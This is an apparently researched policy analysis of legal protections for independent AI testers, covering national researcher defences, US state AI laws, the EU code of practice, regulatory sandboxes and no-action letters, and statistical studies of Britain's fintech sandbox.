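Some countries protect security researchers in general, without naming them in advance. Belgium has done so since February 2023. A researcher there who looks for vulnerabilities in an organisation's systems without its prior consent does not commit the main hacking offences if she does not intend to defraud or harm and does only what is necessary and proportionate to establish the flaw. Under the current version of the law, she must send a short report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. She may not publish without the centre's agreement.

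Portugal also added a defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher's only aim must be to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them, and she may not profit beyond her normal pay. She must report any vulnerabilities immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data she obtained no later than ten days after the repair. The law prohibits certain methods, including attacks that overload a service, phishing and installing malicious software.

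Both laws appeal to AI testers because the company under test has no say in who qualifies. The conditions fit AI research less well, because they are designed for a distinct flaw that someone discovers at a particular moment and the owner then repairs. A study of how often a model gives dangerous medical advice has no obvious moment of discovery from which to count 24 hours, and there may never be a complete repair. Both laws also concern the security of computer systems, so they would help a tester who extracts private data more than one who demonstrates bias. Since they are defences to crimes, they do not oblige a provider to keep anyone's account open.

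There is little evidence so far of how either country's defence applies to AI. Portugal's law is recent, and no court appears to have applied either defence to a test of an AI model.

### US state laws on frontier AI

American states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but without addressing outside researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) examined ten measures in seven states. Four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The measures mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

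Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use an AI model to test other systems, such as a security consultant who asks a chatbot to help interpret a scan of a client's network. It worries that a legal duty to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks will give developers one more reason to refuse such requests. It calls this an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing them before any of these bills existed. Ordinary research also falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe, which California and the states with similar wording define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

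The worry still seems reasonable, because a company trying to prevent a catastrophe will restrict the model abilities that could contribute to one, and must do so long before anyone is hurt. These restrictions also affect people who test the model. If a provider tightens its rules on suspicious prompts to satisfy a state regulator, it will probably suspend some red-teamers' accounts.

The way a law defines a cyberattack can reduce the problem a little. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention whether the target's owner agreed. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. This excludes tests the owner has approved, and disclose.io recommends the wording to other states. But the definition only affects which risks a developer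 must plan for, so the developer can still treat an approved test as misuse and block it. It also doesn't help independent testers who lack authorisation to test a hosted model.

These laws would be a convenient place to add a safe harbor. A state that already requires developers to publish a safety plan could also require them to include the terms under which outsiders may test their models, and forbid them from punishing people who follow those terms.

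### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European Union has come closer to this than any American state. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta declined to sign.

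The chapter covers models that may pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a suitable evaluator after a genuine search. They also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

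They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for their tests or publishing the results. This amounts to both halves of the 2024 proposal. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

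On paper this is the strongest protection that the main developers have accepted, but the promise is made to evaluators whom the company has chosen to give access, using criteria it must publish. Someone who opens an ordinary account and starts testing has no clear claim to it. It also covers only work on systemic risks, so a study of everyday discrimination would probably not count. An evaluator whom a company punished would have to complain to the Commission's AI Office, since the code gives her no obvious right to sue.

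### The protections side by side

| Protection | Tests covered | Who qualifies | Claims barred | Is the account safe? | Who judges good faith? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal (not law) | Research on any harmful model behaviour | Anyone who keeps to the rules | The company's | Yes | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Tests of the adopter's own AI systems | Anyone who meets the conditions | The adopter's | Not stated | Both sides, guided by accepted practice |
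| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Conventional security flaws; excludes model testing | Anyone who meets the conditions | Anthropic's | No promise for model testing | Anthropic |
| British testing defence (no regulations yet) | Tests for illegal sexual material | Persons whom the minister authorises | Criminal charges for listed offences | No | The minister, through prior authorisation and conditions |
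| Belgian and Portuguese defences | Searches for security vulnerabilities | Anyone who meets the conditions | Criminal charges for hacking | No | Prosecutors and courts |
| EU code of practice | Tests for systemic risks | Evaluators to whom the signatory gives access | The signatory's | Yes | Nobody named; the AI Office oversees signatories |

Of the two texts that protect testers' accounts, one is a proposal and the other is a code that lets the company choose the testers. These protections are weakest for someone who uses her own account to test a popular chatbot for faults unrelated to security or catastrophe.

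### Whether attackers would benefit

The usual argument against a broad safe harbor is that attackers would abuse it. A criminal seeking help with malicious software could claim to be a tester, and the provider's own promise would limit its ability to act against him.

The reply is convincing for lawsuits. A promise not to sue protects only people who met its conditions, and the company can check whether they did after it learns how they used the results. An attacker who sold a jailbreak or used it to steal data would fail the conditions, and the company could still sue. Few serious attackers worry about being sued by an AI company anyway, since they are often anonymous or abroad and have already accepted the risk of prosecution.

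Dutch experience suggests that prosecutors and courts can make this kind of judgement. The Netherlands has no statutory defence for researchers, but they ask whether a hacker served the public interest, went no further than necessary and had no milder way to achieve the same aim. In 2013 a court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for entering a medical laboratory's patient files. It accepted that he wanted to expose poor security, but thought he had looked at more than he needed to. In 2020 prosecutors decided not to charge Victor Gevers, who had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account and reported the problem.

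But judging motives afterwards is a problem for honest testers, since neither man could be sure of the outcome when he logged in. A promise to assess motives later will do little to reassure a researcher who is deterred by uncertainty. Conditions she can check for herself, such as reporting within a set time, leaving other people's data alone and not selling the results, are better than a general inquiry into her good faith.

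The argument about attackers is much stronger for accounts. A provider that has to establish the facts before suspending anyone will leave some real attackers active in the meantime. It could instead suspend suspicious accounts as it does now, then quickly restore access for people who can show they were doing research. The workload could be manageable. If 1% of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 came from people who said they were testers, it would have had about 4,000 claims to examine, or roughly 22 a day. Some would be false, but most attackers would prefer to avoid the risk of giving a name, describing a project and accepting responsibility for it.

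Some tests can produce output that is itself harmful, such as an indecent image of a child or a workable method for making a dangerous pathogen. Reviewing these tests afterwards is too late, because the harm may be done before anyone finds out that the tester was lying. It makes sense to approve named people for them in advance, as the British defence would and as OpenAI does for its biological testing, even though this will exclude some honest testers. Most of the research in this dispute, on bias, privacy, false information and ordinary jailbreaks, carries no comparable danger. A company that demands prior approval for all of it gains little safety and gets to choose who may criticise its products.

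## Whether a tester could use a sandbox or a no-action letter

Regulatory sandboxes and no-action letters appeal to testers who distrust company access programmes, because a public body decides who gets relief. But governments designed the existing ones for firms with a product to sell, so the relief mostly covers rules that apply to those firms. An independent tester worries about the provider's terms and the hacking laws, so a researcher who wants to jailbreak a chatbot would gain almost nothing by applying herself. She might benefit if the product's owner applied and included outside testers.

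### An AI sandbox in the European Union

A start-up developing software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, can apply to a national AI sandbox if it is unsure whether the software meets the Act's requirements. The authority that runs the sandbox has three months to answer, and small firms normally pay nothing, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*, the provision on how sandboxes must operate. The Commission published more detailed draft rules in December 2025. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that these would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modifications.

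If the authority accepts the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft rules, the plan must set out objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. It can include testing in real-world conditions, so the start-up might try its software on real applicants at an employer that agrees to take part.

The authority then supervises the work. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces the amended article, which has the authority advise the participant on how to comply and help it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The data protection authority also takes part if the software uses personal data. If the tests show that the software marks women down, the start-up must address the problem. If it cannot, the authority may suspend or end the test.

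When the project finishes, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons learned. The participant can also ask for written proof of what it successfully completed. The participant can show both documents to the bodies that later check its compliance, and they must take them positively into account. Under the draft rules, though, neither document is a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. The European Commission can read the exit report only with the participant's consent, and the report becomes public only if the participant and the authority both explicitly agree.

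Participants who follow the plan and the guidance are exempt from fines under the Act. The exemption can also cover other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws was actively involved and gave guidance. But a woman the software unfairly rejected could still sue.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of EU amendments published in July 2026, moved the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. Most governments needed the extra time, since only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Marcelin says that only Spain had a running sandbox in August 2025, and that it began with 12 high-risk systems. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes Denmark's sandbox as operational. The counts may differ because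 Denmark's began as a service for questions about data protection law.

Most popular chatbots would belong in a separate sandbox, if one opens. The amended article allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for certain systems it supervises itself. These include products built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer, a description that fits ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office does not have to open this sandbox, and smaller firms would get priority if it did.

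### State sandboxes in Utah and Texas

Under Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), a company enters the state's sandbox by signing a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates its field. The agreement can temporarily exempt the company from a particular state rule, reduce fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before it pays a penalty. A company that only needs to know how a rule applies to its product can sign a "joint interpretation agreement" instead.

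The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for getting an agreement for a health product. The company begins with an informal conversation and a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If the office likes the idea, the company writes a second proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, which outside experts review. The company must show that it has the necessary skill and money and a plan for monitoring risks, and that consumers stand to benefit substantially. It also gives the office a demonstration or test version of the product, which the staff can red-team. The two sides then negotiate the final terms and sign.

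An agreement lasts for up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The company reports data every month, and the office audits it. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office explains that the relief covers only administrative enforcement by the state. People who are harmed can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges. Most of the agreements the office describes concern health care, including one that allows an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions.

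Utah discloses much more about its sandbox than the EU requires its members to. It publishes the signed agreements and the long proposals, with confidential material removed. It also expects companies in health pilots to issue a public report each quarter that includes how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI.

A similar law took effect in Texas on 1 January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) lets a participant test an AI system without an otherwise required state licence for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. The attorney general and state agencies may not punish the participant for breaking a waived law during the test, but some prohibitions on harmful uses of AI cannot be waived. Participants report to the state every quarter, and the state keeps their trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

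### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the US Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would create a national programme in which a company could ask for a waiver of federal agency rules that hinder an AI product or a way of developing one. The applicant would need a US business, or a plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. The application would go to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would forward it within 14 days to every agency whose rules were involved. Each agency would then have 90 days to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks to health, safety, property and fair trading.

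If an agency missed its deadline, the White House office would presume that the agency had no objection. If an agency refused, the applicant could appeal to the director of the White House office, who could approve the waiver. The director could also propose waivers that companies could then apply to use. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, so a company could be exempt from a rule for up to ten years. Consumers would keep their rights to sue for damages, and companies would have to report any harm within 72 hours.

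Cruz argued that the bill would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he also said a sandbox "is not a free pass", because laws on consumer protection, negligence and copyright would still apply. In another committee statement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, supporters pointed out that more than fifty countries had set up sandboxes for financial services. They also expected the programme to help legislators keep rules up to date. Each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could vote on it under a fast-track procedure.

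The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, attacked the bill in September 2026. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform had made a similar argument a year earlier in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, warning that the White House could give individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions as political favours, with little transparency or oversight.

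The text of the bill supports much of this criticism. An agency that is too busy to reply loses its say, and a political office whose task under the programme is to promote AI can overrule an agency that refuses. The director would also have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the waiver's terms and could not correct the problem. The bill lists decisions that people could challenge in court, but it does not clearly include the director's decision to overrule an agency. The complaint about transparency is weaker, because the director would have to name every company with a waiver in an annual report to Congress and describe any harm to the public.

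The bill had not become law by February 2026, when the AI legislation database AGORA recorded its text in the entry *SANDBOX Act* (2025).

### No-action letters and the lender Upstart

In 2019 TurnKey Jet asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a no-action letter because it wanted to sell digital tokens that customers could spend on private flights. If the tokens were securities, the company would have had to register them. SEC staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described. Those facts included that the company would not use the proceeds to build its platform and would sell each token for one dollar.

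The SEC publishes this correspondence, although a requester can ask for a delay of up to 120 days. Other firms read the letters for clues to what the staff will accept, so one company's letter can help many others even when they have no right to rely on it.

In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, issued a no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart used machine learning to assess borrowers by their education and work history as well as their credit records. Such data can stand in for race or sex, so Upstart wanted reassurance about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. The bureau's staff wrote that they did not presently intend to recommend action against Upstart under the Act over its model. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model for unequal results and share the findings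 with the bureau over three years.

In 2019 the bureau published some of the results, which Upstart had supplied itself. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model would have, at average interest rates that were 16% lower. The company's tests showed no disparities that required further analysis.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, also tested the platform in February 2020. It compared the offers Upstart made to hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over the life of a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. This is very close to what an independent AI tester does when she probes a model for bias, but the no-action letter protected only Upstart and not the group that tested it.

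The bureau gave Upstart another three-year letter in November 2020, but ended it in June 2022 at the company's request. Upstart wanted to make substantial changes to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. Later that year, the bureau withdrew the policy under which it had issued the letters.

Neither letter bound anyone outside the bureau. A borrower who believed the model had discriminated against her could still have sued Upstart under the Act, and other regulators could have brought their own cases.

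### Three questions for a tester

Three questions help show whether any of these arrangements would suit a tester. Does the body that grants relief have authority over the legal claims she fears? Does the tester apply, or does the product's owner? Would the timetable and confidentiality rules let her publish promptly?

| Arrangement | What the granting body can give up | Who applies | Time before relief begins | What becomes public |
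|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI sandbox | Fines under the AI Act, and sometimes under other laws | A company that develops, or plans to develop, an AI system for the market | Up to three months for a decision, plus time to agree on a plan | The exit report, if both sides agree; the authority's annual report or a summary |
| Utah agreement | Administrative enforcement of specified state rules | A person or company with actual or intended customers in Utah | No fixed limit | The agreement and an edited proposal; quarterly reports for health pilots |
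| Texas programme | Action by the attorney general and state agencies over waived state laws | A person who wants to test an AI system | No limit in the statute | No public report by participants; the state reports annually to the legislature |
| SANDBOX Act (a bill) | Enforcement of specified federal agency rules | A person who has or plans a US business | About five months if everyone uses the full time allowed | A notice to consumers |
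| SEC staff letter | A staff recommendation to enforce securities law | A person or firm unsure whether a plan is lawful | No fixed limit | The request and reply, sometimes after a delay |

A researcher who sends adversarial prompts from her own account mainly fears that the provider will close the account or sue her for violating its terms. None of the public bodies in the table can waive a provider's claims. She may also fear a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that is a federal statute, so neither a state nor an agency that waives its own rules can suspend it. Relief from fines under the EU AI Act would help her little because the Act gives her few duties.

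As written, the Texas programme comes closest to protecting a tester. The statute refers to waiving "a law or regulation", which might include the state's hacking law, and it does not say that a participant must own the system she tests. But the legislature wrote it to let people test AI systems without a business licence. The state is unlikely to suspend a criminal law so that an outsider can attack a company's product. Even if it did, the statute restrains only the attorney general and state agencies, while local district attorneys bring most criminal cases in Texas.

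A no-action letter from the Justice Department would be more useful, since the department controls federal prosecutions. The department already made a promise to a whole class of researchers in its 2022 charging policy, but a letter could settle questions the policy leaves open, such as whether persuading a model to reveal its hidden instructions is unauthorised access. Companies can already use a comparable procedure to ask the department whether a planned payment would break the law on foreign bribery. The department must answer a complete request within 30 days, and a favourable opinion gives the company a presumption in court that it complied. Congress created that presumption by statute and would probably have to do the same for AI testers. Even with that protection, the provider could still close the researcher's account.

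A no-action letter suits a tester better than most sandboxes because the person planning the conduct makes the request, so she would not need the provider's help. But she would have to identify herself and describe the test in advance. If the answer were unfavourable, her request would be written evidence that she knew her plan might be illegal. A researcher who is already nervous may therefore prefer not to ask.

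Sandboxes usually require the product's owner to apply. The regulator needs to deal with someone who can change the product when a test goes wrong and pay for any damage, and an outsider can do neither. In the EU, an outside tester could not put a chatbot into a sandbox by herself. Most independent testing happens after release, but under the draft rules even the chatbot's provider could not enter a version already on sale unless the provider was significantly changing it.

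The application process is also slow. If the researcher discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses, its users need to know within days or weeks. An EU authority can take three months to answer an application, before any testing begins. That is about as long as the entire confidentiality period in Longpre and colleagues' proposal, and by then the provider may have replaced the model. Upstart faced the same problem as a provider, and gave up its no-action letter to avoid waiting for a review.

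In the EU, confidentiality is a more serious problem than delay, because the company can veto publication of the exit report. That makes sense for a start-up that wants advice from its regulator, since it may be more candid about a fault if its competitors will not read about it. But independent testing is meant to produce results that the company cannot suppress. A researcher who needed the provider's consent to publish would be in much the same position as a participant in a private bounty programme.

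### Bringing outside testers into a sandbox

A sandbox could still help testers if the product's owner applied and agreed to include them. EU law leaves room for this. Under Article 58, providers may apply in partnership with "other relevant third parties", and sandboxes must make it easier to involve others, including individual researchers. The wording does not exclude people who want to attack the system, though the drafters were probably thinking of cooperation with universities and laboratories.

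The sandbox plan could then give testers much of the protection of a safe harbor. The provider would authorise the tests in writing, which would address its claims for unauthorised access and breach of its terms of service. It would promise to keep the testers' accounts open, and all sides would agree in advance when the testers could publish. If the provider later accused a tester of acting in bad faith, the authority would already know what she had permission to do and could help settle the dispute, a role nobody has under HackerOne's safe harbor.

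Regulators can also give developers a reason to accept outside testers by offering relief from fines or the chance of a favourable exit report. An authority could require developers to admit testers as a condition of joining the sandbox, at least for products that many people will use. It should choose the testers itself, or let a university or research funder do so, to keep the developer from picking friendly critics.

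Utah has taken a step in this direction. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy red-teams products itself and says that outside evaluators it approves will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. These evaluators work for the review process and do not choose their own questions, but the state has established that a company seeking relief should expect outsiders to look for faults in its product.

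Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is the nearest existing model for pairing testers with products. A government agency and the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, launched it in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined complete applications, such as tools for hospitals and banks, instead of only the underlying models. This is valuable because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

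The organisers published their lessons that May. They found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on how an organisation used its application, and that suitable test data seldom existed, so testers often had to create it. They also advised testers to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to be careful when using one AI model to grade another. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme. Singapore also has a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for testers and developers, which IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* lists as running.

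The pilot shows that companies will let outside specialists examine their AI products when a government arranges the introduction. It is weaker evidence that they would accept critics. The participants volunteered, and the testers were firms with commercial reasons to stay on good terms with potential clients. The pilot's aim was to learn how to test AI applications well, and it gave the testers no legal protection. An academic who wanted to show that a bank's chatbot treated customers unfairly would still have needed the bank's agreement.

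Any such arrangement also depends on an owner that wants to take part, and the providers most in need of scrutiny may be the least likely to apply.

### Government testing agreements

Governments can also arrange to test models themselves. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Government testers do not have to guess whether they are breaching a company's terms, because the company has invited them. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so such an agreement can allow findings to be published.

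In August 2026, the White House finished a broader framework that the president had ordered on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that it provides for tests, before wide release, of whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can decline to take part.

The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it is difficult to judge how well it would serve the public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. He nevertheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system, which is hard to reconcile with the official claim that it is voluntary. If developers do feel unable to refuse, the government could use that influence to insist on independent testers and public results.

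For now, the framework does well on the first of the three questions, since a participating developer can waive its own claims. It does badly on the second for anyone outside government, because the arrangement is between the state and the developer. The answer to the third depends on terms the public has not seen. The framework's subject is also narrow. Government specialists may be the best people to measure whether an unreleased model can break into a power company, a test that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they are unlikely to run all the smaller studies of bias, privacy and bad advice that independent researchers want to do.

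A government could extend its own permission to some of those researchers by negotiating access for a group of university testers in the same agreement, with a fixed date after which they could publish whatever they found. The developer would know who the testers were, which would address its concern about attackers posing as researchers. The government would also have a reason to object if the developer closed their accounts. Researchers who wanted to test a chatbot without asking anyone first would still need a general safe harbor from its provider.

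## What statistical studies show about who enters sandboxes and what follows

Firms that enter Britain's financial sandbox are more likely to raise money and to stay in business than similar firms outside it. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference the sandbox causes, and none of their studies measures whether customers were safer. Nearly all the data come from financial technology, or fintech, because financial regulators have run sandboxes for a decade and AI regulators have barely started.

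### Britain's financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five admission criteria. An applicant must do financial business in the UK or support a firm that does, offer a genuine innovation, show an identifiable benefit to consumers, need the sandbox for its test, and be ready to start testing. A case officer then helps the firm design a small test with real customers. The FCA can waive rules or promise not to take enforcement action, but it most often grants a restricted authorisation, which lets a firm do regulated business only on the scale of its test.

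The FCA took applications in batches, called cohorts, until 2021 and has accepted them year-round since then. The FCA (2026) released figures for the whole life of the programme in reply to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016–2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohort 6 (2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
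| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some of the recent applications may still have been awaiting a decision. The two main studies of the first five cohorts count 118 and 111 firms rather than 131, probably in part because the FCA publishes a firm's name only when the firm starts testing.

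The FCA judged the first year a success. Of the 24 firms in the first cohort, three-quarters completed their tests, and at least 40% of those (seven or eight firms) received investment during or after the test. The FCA gave no figure for similar firms outside the sandbox, so its report cannot show how many would have found investors anyway.

### How a useless sandbox can appear to work

Suppose 100 start-ups apply to a sandbox that does nothing for them. Half are strong firms with an 80% chance of surviving five years, and half are weak firms with a 40% chance. The regulator has some skill in telling them apart, so 20 of the 25 firms it admits are strong.

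| | Strong firms | Weak firms | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 20 | 5 | 18 | 72% |
| Rejected | 30 | 45 | 42 | 56% |

The admitted firms do 16 percentage points better, although the sandbox has changed nothing. Anyone who simply compared members with non-members would mistake this selection effect for a benefit of the programme.

Researchers can match each entrant with a firm of the same age, industry and location outside the sandbox. But matching removes only the differences that show up in the data. A regulator also reads the test plan and talks to the founders, and commercial databases do not record what the regulator learns.

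Staggered cohorts offer a better comparison. If the 25 firms enter in two batches a year apart, the second batch has passed the same selection but has not yet had any help. If the sandbox has no effect, the two batches should do equally well during that year. But firms choose when to apply, and the FCA admits only those that are ready to test. A firm that has just finished its product may be about to raise money whether or not it gets in. The comparison also ends when the second batch enters, so it is little use for studying long-term effects. It cannot be used to study survival, because a firm has to survive until its entry date to be in the second batch.

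Rejected applicants also wanted to join, but comparing them with admitted firms produces the misleading 16-point gap in the example. They are a much more useful comparison group if the regulator scores applicants, because researchers can then compare firms just above the pass mark with firms just below it. The result would still apply only to borderline firms, and the effect on the best applicants might be larger or smaller.

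### Funding after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) published the first systematic study of the sandbox's effect on funding, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, which they later revised. They studied the first five cohorts, leaving out later ones because the FCA had begun to ask for particular kinds of innovation. They found 106 of the 118 entrants in PitchBook, a commercial database of investments. Removing large firms and incomplete records left 56. They recorded how much each firm raised in every quarter from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. Firms raised money in only about 6% of those quarters.

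Their main method relies on the staggered cohorts. In simplified form, the model is:

Money raised = the firm's usual level + the effect of that calendar quarter + β × (1 after entry, 0 before)

β is the estimated effect of entry. It measures how much more fundraising changed at firms that had entered than at firms still waiting to enter. Cornelli and colleagues estimated that entry increased the amount raised by about 15% over the following two years. It also increased the chance of raising any money in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, which is about half of the average chance. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and faded after about two years. Early entrants had not been pulling ahead of later ones before they entered, which supports the method.

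They also matched 54 of the entrants with 158 similar fintech firms that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. The FCA does not name the firms it rejects, so some of the 158 may be failed applicants. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, compared with 60% of the matched firms. The chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter also rose by just under two percentage points after entry.

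The survival result is the weakest of these. The 15-point gap is almost the same as the one in the invented example, so a regulator that was modestly good at choosing firms could produce it even if the sandbox helped none of them. A firm must also be in business to enter a sandbox, so any matched firm that failed before its counterpart entered would make the sandbox look better.

The funding result held up in many checks. Cornelli and colleagues tried other matching methods, statistical models designed for data with many zeros, and adjustments for differences between cohorts. They also compared different investors in the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out the explanation that the firm had improved and become equally attractive to everyone. After entry, funding from foreign and first-time investors grew more than funding from British and existing ones. The increase was also larger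 for young firms and for those whose chief executive had no legal background. This fits the idea that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and helps founders who know little about regulation. But a firm about to launch a product may also seek new investors, so the timing problem remains.

The 15% figure needs more caution than the 3.1-point estimate for the chance of raising money because, unlike that estimate, it depends on the unit of measurement. Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, since firms raised nothing in many quarters. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, that logarithm rises by 0.7 if the amounts are in millions of dollars, and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. The 15% is therefore not a true percentage. They convert it to about $700,000 per firm by applying it to an average of $4.7 million, which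 a few very large deals pull up.

The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report lists both results among its key statistics, saying that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and raise 15% more. Cornelli and colleagues warn more than once that entry to the sandbox is not random, but the list omits this warning.

### Whether the sandbox improves firms or picks good ones

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and tried to separate the two explanations. They left out firms more than seven years old at entry and paired each of the others with a randomly chosen start-up from the same industry and founding year. The comparison firms came from a database of high-growth companies, so they were stronger than typical start-ups. This left 46 pairs with usable company accounts and 38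 with fundraising data. Their model has two terms of interest:

Outcome = β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + adjustments for industry, date, age and location

Here β measures how admitted firms differ from the firms they are paired with, and γ measures how firms change after they enter the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues call these the screening effect and momentum. The screening effect includes both the FCA's choice among applicants and any tendency of better firms to apply.

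Hellmann and colleagues found some evidence of screening and none of momentum. Sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 at the paired firms, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. None of the after-entry estimates in the paired samples was statistically significant. In the raw figures, sandbox firms raised money less often after entry (16% of quarters) than before it (20%). Allowing up to five comparison firms for each entrant made little difference. When they compared sandbox firms only with each other, they found signs of growth in assets and staff, but only at the weakest conventional level of significance.

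The study found no significant effect, but it had too few firms to rule one out. The main estimate is that entry reduced the chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The earlier study's 3.1-point rise is well within that range, but a 50% rise is not. Firms in this sample raised money more often to begin with, so a 50% rise would be about 7.5 points.

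Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from a difference between the models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of sandbox entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Unless researchers adjust for this, the main estimate in such a model applies to a firm for which all these variables are zero (here, a brand-new firm outside London run by a woman), not to the average entrant.

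Together, the two studies make it likely that sandbox firms were stronger than their rivals from the start. Entering a sandbox plausibly also helped them raise money, at least for a year or two, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

Hellmann and colleagues found more encouraging results for firms outside the sandbox. Each additional sandbox entrant from an industry was followed two quarters later by roughly 10% more new high-growth companies in that industry, and a year later by about 4% more companies raising money. They suggest that competitors learn from the sandbox what the regulator will accept. They call this strong evidence, which seems overstated, because only these two of their eight estimates for the year after entry were significant at the 5% level. A promising new technology could also have drawn firms into both the industry and the sandbox.

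### Comparisons between countries

Goo and Heo, in *The impact of the regulatory sandbox on the fintech industry*, compared nine countries that adopted sandboxes early and found that venture investment in fintech grew after adoption. The selection problem applies to countries too, because a government is more likely to open a sandbox when its fintech companies are already growing and asking for one. Nine countries are also too few to separate the sandbox's effect from everything else that changed at the time. The result is consistent with a benefit but adds little to the British studies, which could compare firms under the same regulator.

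### Who gets in

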